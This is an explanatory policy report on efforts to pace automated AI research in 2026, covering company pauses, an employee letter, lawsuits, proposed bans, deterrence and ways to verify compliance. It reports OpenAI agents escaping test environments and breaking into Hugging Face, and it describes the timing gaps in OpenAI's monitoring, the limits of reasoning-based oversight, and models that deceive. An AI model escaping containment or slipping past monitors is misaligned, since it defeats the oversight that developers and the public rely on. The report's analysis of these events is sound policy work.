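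No pause followed. The offer required nothing of Anthropic unless its rivals met conditions that were unlikely to be met soon, and the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before. Nolan notes that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals, which the company denies. In the company's favour, the offer is what one would expect from a player in a stag hunt who prefers mutual restraint but won't hold back alone. Anthropic also told governments and rivals what they would have to build to get it to stop.

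### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, they believed that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

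The statement began with about 1,200 signatures, and Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The post also includes a rough count of support at three companies, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

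| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz also noticed that Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, was conspicuously absent. Some staff may not have seen the statement, and others may have been reluctant to sign in public, so the low percentages don't show that most staff disagreed.

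The letter is good evidence that concern about automated research is common among the people working on it, many of whom would lose money if AI companies grew more slowly. But the signatories didn't commit to anything by signing. Some of them already had the power to slow their own companies, and they asked the government to make slowing down possible.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. One of them said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes this remark in the letter's defence. The remark would reassure investors, but under that definition AI progress could be considered paced even if it doubled in speed.

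### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly left their test environments and acted on the internet without permission, and other companies had less serious incidents. OpenAI responded with a series of pauses, first suspending internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that the company restored limited access after adding new tests and closer monitoring.

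A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the pause to the attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while it tested smaller ones.

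OpenAI also introduced rules under which its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm or pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the activity it watches. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the system relies partly on models' written reasoning, although research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real goals.

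OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means taking as long as needed to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not accepting a fixed delay.

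A less generous interpretation is that OpenAI was repairing its own security. It admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools, and it kept much of its work with Astra on hold only until it could move that work to more secure systems. It may also have needed to keep its staff. Several people who had led its safety work had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

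On 20 September, despite the measures OpenAI had taken in August, another agent got past its restrictions, and the company stopped running its most capable models altogether. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company promised not to resume until it had confirmed that it had fixed the weakness and had tested the system further. OpenAI showed that it would stop its most advanced work at short notice, but it also decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

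Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Training now takes place in environments without internet access, and OpenAI has strengthened its controls against unauthorised access. These changes may outlast the pause and matter more than the lost training time.

### Amodei's call for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress across the industry. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12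 months, agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be capable enough to take over the entire internet.

In 2023 Amodei saw little point in a pause because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thought that even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Under pacing, companies could continue training models but would take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm this.

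His plan had three parts:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI also promised to admit outside evaluators.

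However, Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Some estimates put that lead at only a few months, far less than the year or two he hoped to gain. If they are right, the plan would need an agreement with China to achieve its purpose.

Critics doubted that the companies' call for a slowdown was sincere. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was a bid to control regulation or an election stunt. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk supported the call, but he had a commercial interest because Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. In the same month,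 Anthropic and OpenAI announced progress in automating their own research (Fortune, 2026, *What is recursive self-improvement?*).

Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is the best answer to these critics. It made the promise without requiring its rivals to do the same, and a company planning to race in secret would have good reason to keep outsiders away. The promise's value depends on what the evaluators are free to publish. If they can report only to Anthropic, rivals will be no better able to see whether the company has slowed down.

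### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, mostly through their public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' letter as an early sign of coordination, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

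Two weeks earlier, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged frontier developers to work together, which the suit alleges is illegal. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was likely to be the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Felstead (2026) explained the legal problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* before the suit began. American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose, and a formal pause might count as one. Safety may be no defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from engineers who had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it endangered the public. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

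A pause is more likely to work if companies make firm commitments, check on one another and punish anyone who cheats, but those features would also help to prove in court that an illegal agreement existed. This makes the coordinated pause that Anthropic says it would join legally risky. The law clearly allows a company to pause alone, but Anthropic considers that almost useless. Felstead thinks the clearest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, because developers would not be conspiring if they stopped to obey it.

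The companies can fairly say that they publicly endorsed an essay and never agreed on a speed. Amodei had also acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to help make discussions between companies possible. But the threat of a lawsuit could give companies an excuse not to slow down, even though it doesn't prevent any of them from doing so alone. The suit may discourage closer cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers have to consider the cost of years in court.

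### Anthropic's warnings and its work

In its June essay, Anthropic warned that the occasional misalignment in current models might become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people lost control. It has nevertheless continued to give Claude more of its AI research. Coxon's accusation was about this race to build models that can improve themselves.

Amodei defends Anthropic's approach by arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants Anthropic to build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that companies compete on safety. This argument could justify working on dangerous systems, but it doesn't make them safe, since Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still not be careful enough.

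### Racing or conditional cooperation

OpenAI has given up speed at least twice while its rivals continued, at some disadvantage to itself. But its pauses were short, and they dealt with dangers that could hurt OpenAI before anyone else. A company whose agents break into other firms' computers can expect lawsuits, investigations and resignations. In most models of the AI race, a disaster harms everyone, whereas here even a selfish company had reason to stop and fix the problem. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI does not always put speed first. They do not show that it would give up its position to protect the rest of the world.

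Conditional cooperators would slow down if they saw their rivals do so. Anthropic's statements in February and June fit this description, but its conduct has hardly been tested. Anthropic did not follow when OpenAI paused in August. This is only weak evidence that it would not keep its offer, because OpenAI's pause was partial and temporary, and Anthropic had asked for a verified slowdown by several companies. The endorsements of Amodei's essay might still make restraint more likely, since in a stag hunt even a non-binding statement can do so if it convinces each player that the others will join in. But the four leaders did not say how much they would slow down, so nobody could tell whether one of them had broken their word.

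The companies continued to automate research, paused when their own systems failed, and offered to do more if others would. According to Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. His company was the one that paused, whereas Anthropic's leaders expected a pause by a single company to accomplish little.

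A fairer test of conditional cooperation would be whether other leading developers slowed their research within a few months of evaluators confirming that one had done so. A company could also prove its intentions by delaying a profitable model because of how much research AI had automated. OpenAI's pauses were triggered by hacking and security failures instead. Anthropic may be the first to delay a model over automated research, because it has told investors that it could soon reach its own threshold for accelerated research. Its policy no longer makes a pause automatic, so its leaders would have to decide to pause.

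## What governments have done and could do

Governments could make the decision to pause themselves instead of leaving it to companies. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on how frontier developers manage and report severe risks, but these rules don't limit how much AI research a company may automate. In the autumn of 2026, American politicians proposed bans and Britain proposed an international agreement, but none of these had taken effect by early December.

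### Fear, dependence and delay

A government may fear that its country will lose its independence if it falls behind in the AI race, whereas a company may lose its customers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country with sole control of superintelligence to the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI. They warn that officials who find defeat unacceptable might tolerate a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, a risk more than 30,000 times lower.

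Governments also depend on private developers for information. On 28 November 2026, two days before he called for a global agreement on AI, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute can test models itself, but when it wrote to warn Burnham about automated research, its evidence included figures from OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

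Official procedure is slow. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes one attempt to collect better information. In January 2024, the US government used emergency powers to question AI developers, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which it never finalised. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, automated research makes progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so they want governments to prepare their responses before an explosion begins.

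### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states' fear of one another could also restrain them. Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every other country is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate them. Either way, its rivals have a reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could retaliate.

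Rivals could begin by spying on the project. They could then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished model performed badly, or openly attack a data centre's power and cooling systems with malicious software. If that failed, they could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten unrelated targets, although Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. Burying a data centre would offer limited protection because spies and hackers could still get in. Construction could also take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars.

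Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers are already in a position of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but that states need to make it safer. They recommend stating in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary consumer service by mistake. In their view, the standoff would be temporary and would give states time to negotiate a slow, jointly supervised route to superintelligence and a way to share the benefits.

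Deterrence works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. A new data centre is visible from space, but a software intelligence explosion could run on machines that a company already has. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a rival that took three months to notice would miss as much progress as now takes two and a half years. False alarms are a danger too. Suppose a state watches 20 foreign projects, only one of which is dangerous, and its spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. On average they would wrongly flag about two of the 19 harmless ones, so most of the flagged projects would be harmless.

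It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Everyone would recognise a nuclear strike, but companies automate research gradually. For example, a foreign government could not work out when to act from Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. States might attack ordinary research if the threshold is too low, or act too late if it is too high. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting such thresholds is a political problem with no neat technical solution.

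*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race but warns that it could lead to war. It points out that if developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, states could threaten their projects only with missiles. This concern conflicts with ordinary security advice. Fist and colleagues want American companies to protect their models from theft by foreign governments, while Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists but not the most determined states. Even successful sabotage would probably only delay advanced AI, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

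### What existing rules require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models they use only internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But Fist and colleagues note that neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific about automated research, such as how much of the work AI does or how often people check the results. The laws also would not have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

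The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules, including the code, either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify which measurements to report. A company could therefore follow the rules without giving officials the figures they would need to notice that AI had taken over most of its research.

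Several bills in the US Congress would fill part of this gap. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the government confidential assessments of the risks from internal use and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover internal models that have shown, unprompted, that they can automate or greatly speed up AI research. Both were still pending when Fist and colleagues reviewed them in August.

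Researchers disagree about how much companies should have to reveal. Fist and colleagues would require companies to disclose publicly only how they manage the risks, and want them to publish measurements of automated research voluntarily. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors, because companies' voluntary reports are incomplete and inconsistent. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Keeping these reports confidential would protect trade secrets but prevent outside researchers from checking the government's conclusions.

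### Bans on superintelligence and self-improvement

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules and started reviewing models. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

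*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can disempower humanity. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities, so the ban could apply well before AI reaches that level. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced his plans, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

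The bill would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes today's models as able to automate research, which suggests the bill would outlaw them. Reason is a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, but the criticism follows from the text. Supporters of a pause might reply that the bill is meant to stop today's most advanced systems.

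In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, and he hoped some Republicans would support it. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced plans for a temporary ban as part of a wider AI bill, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). The difficulty is deciding what to ban. When an interviewer asked Casar how a ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

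A ban based on Ord's broad definition might cover engineers who use AI to write a little code. If the ban used Anthropic's narrow definition, it would apply only to a system that could develop its own successor without human help, and by then it might be too late to stop. A more practical law might limit how many important research decisions AI could make without human approval. To enforce it, officials would need information that current rules do not require companies to report.

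### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
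- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The Prime Minister's Office describes AI that improves itself without human direction as a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. More openness would make an intelligence explosion easier to notice, but the four aims include no limit on automated research and no penalty for a country that ignores them. Nobody yet knows how to achieve the first aim reliably. In the letter that Faisal quotes, the institute's leaders told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend.

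Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British law alone could do little to slow developers in the United States or China. But a country might more easily persuade others to accept inspections if it had already imposed them on companies at home.

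### Pacing as a conditional plan

Fist and colleagues examined the employees' request for tools to pace automated research and found it too vague to serve as a policy. They propose that the government and companies agree in advance on thresholds that mark which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous. One example is an AI system discovering an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move researchers and compute to safety work, defences against misuse or products for customers. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

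In the report, Fist and colleagues make 23 recommendations that they consider worthwhile even if no intelligence explosion happens. For example, they would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside frontier companies. They do not think current evidence justifies slowing research, but they worry that an unprepared government would respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres, which would also prevent beneficial uses of AI.

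Chan and colleagues set three priorities for governments: finding out how far companies have automated their research, developing ways to steer or limit an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. To steer or limit an explosion, they suggest restricting how much a system's capabilities can increase within a given period and testing some research systems on isolated networks. Governments could also arrange with data centre operators to halt particular research projects in an emergency without shutting down everything else. Preparation would include plans for a loss of control, better medical defences against biological attacks, and safeguards against governments' own misuse of AI.

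Governments could abuse the power to slow AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except a favourite. It could then gain privileged access to the most advanced AI as the other companies fell behind. Courts, legislators and independent auditors would need enough information to challenge such a decision, and they would struggle to get it if companies reported in secret to the executive branch alone.

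Delay also harms people. If AI would have produced an important cure, some people will die waiting for it. The argument for accepting this harm is that progress can resume after a pause, whereas people may never recover from losing control of AI. This argument is stronger for a short pause with a clear safety purpose than for an open-ended ban. To reduce the harm, Fist and colleagues propose slowing the most dangerous research while allowing companies to keep developing applications of existing AI.

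A less careful rival might also overtake a country that slows down. Fist and colleagues put the American lead over China at about eight months, so a one-year halt in the United States alone could leave it four months behind. They recommend tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment to extend the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary moratoriums would fail because armed forces want capabilities such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is weaker if states can check what their rivals are doing.

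### Two nuclear precedents

The Baruch Plan was an early attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines. An earlier American study had found that inspections alone were not enough, because the same materials could fuel a power station or a bomb. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could use its United Nations veto to escape punishment for cheating.

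The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, and it refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement could fail for similar reasons if China had to admit inspectors while American companies kept their lead. AI chips, like uranium, can be used for both permitted and forbidden purposes.

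The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was much more successful. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in December 1987, and it banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They exchanged lists of missiles and their locations, allowed inspectors to visit at short notice and watch the destruction, and agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

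The inspectors at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk had to tell permitted items from banned ones that looked similar, a problem that would also arise with AI. The factory assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. The inspectors could measure and X-ray shipments to tell the two apart without learning everything about the SS-25's design. The complete ban on the SS-20 made their job easier, because a single one would have proved that the Soviet Union was cheating. If the treaty had allowed 100, inspectors would have had to find and count every one.

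The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. The inspections had given both sides enough confidence to disarm, but they could not guarantee that later leaders would keep the agreement.

### Why AI research is harder to observe

A better training method is harder to track than a large object like a missile, because it is information that can leave a building through a cable or in a researcher's memory. Inspectors could find large data centres and count the chips inside, but the same chips can run a customer service chatbot one day and an automated researcher the next. The amount of hardware needed to reach a given capability also shrinks over time. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that training may be becoming at least ten times as efficient every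 year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years.

Researchers are developing several ways to check how other countries use their chips. The table shows the four that Fist and colleagues describe.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Training and running models use electricity in different patterns | A cheater could make one look like the other |
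| Secure chips | The chip confirms certain facts about the code it is running | Current security features need major improvements |
| Spot checks | Inspectors repeat a small sample of the declared work and compare results | They cannot check work on hidden computers |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines secret data, reports only whether anyone broke the rules, and erases its memory | The other side might trick the AI |

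Spot checks could work well against large violations. If inspectors randomly repeat 1% of computing jobs and a company disguises 500 forbidden jobs among them, the inspectors have a 99% chance of repeating at least one. If the company needs only 50 forbidden jobs, the chance falls to 39%. Inspectors would also need to know about all the relevant computers and recognise a violation when they saw it.

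Automated research creates a further problem for monitoring with power meters. A meter might distinguish a large training run from a model answering customers, but AI systems doing research might use electricity in much the same way as a customer's coding agent. An agreement to limit training runs would therefore be easier to check than one to limit automated research, even though the research is what could drive an intelligence explosion.

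None of these methods is ready. Fist and colleagues estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on them. They propose a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to speed up the work, and think a good set of test hardware might cost tens of millions of dollars. Without better tools, countries might be able to enforce a limit only through intrusive inspections or data centre shutdowns. As with the INF Treaty, a complete halt may be easier to verify than a limit on speed.

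### China's stated position

China's official documents support human control of AI but oppose American efforts to restrict the country's access to technology. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control. It also objects to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and to unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese national standards committee released in September 2024, lists the risk that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

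China also wants the United Nations to play a central role. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports international cooperation through the UN, and that month in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new global organisation for AI. These documents show that Chinese officials recognise the possibility of losing control of AI, but they do not commit China to slowing automated research or opening its data centres to foreign inspectors.

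American export controls could make such commitments harder to obtain. Fist and colleagues want the United States to tighten the controls while negotiating with China, because a longer American lead would allow more time for safety work. Chinese officials could see this as an attempt to lock in an American advantage, much as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan. Even so, companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. Fist and colleagues suggest that the two governments use their talks on AI risk to agree on which verification methods each would accept, before either has to decide whether to slow down.
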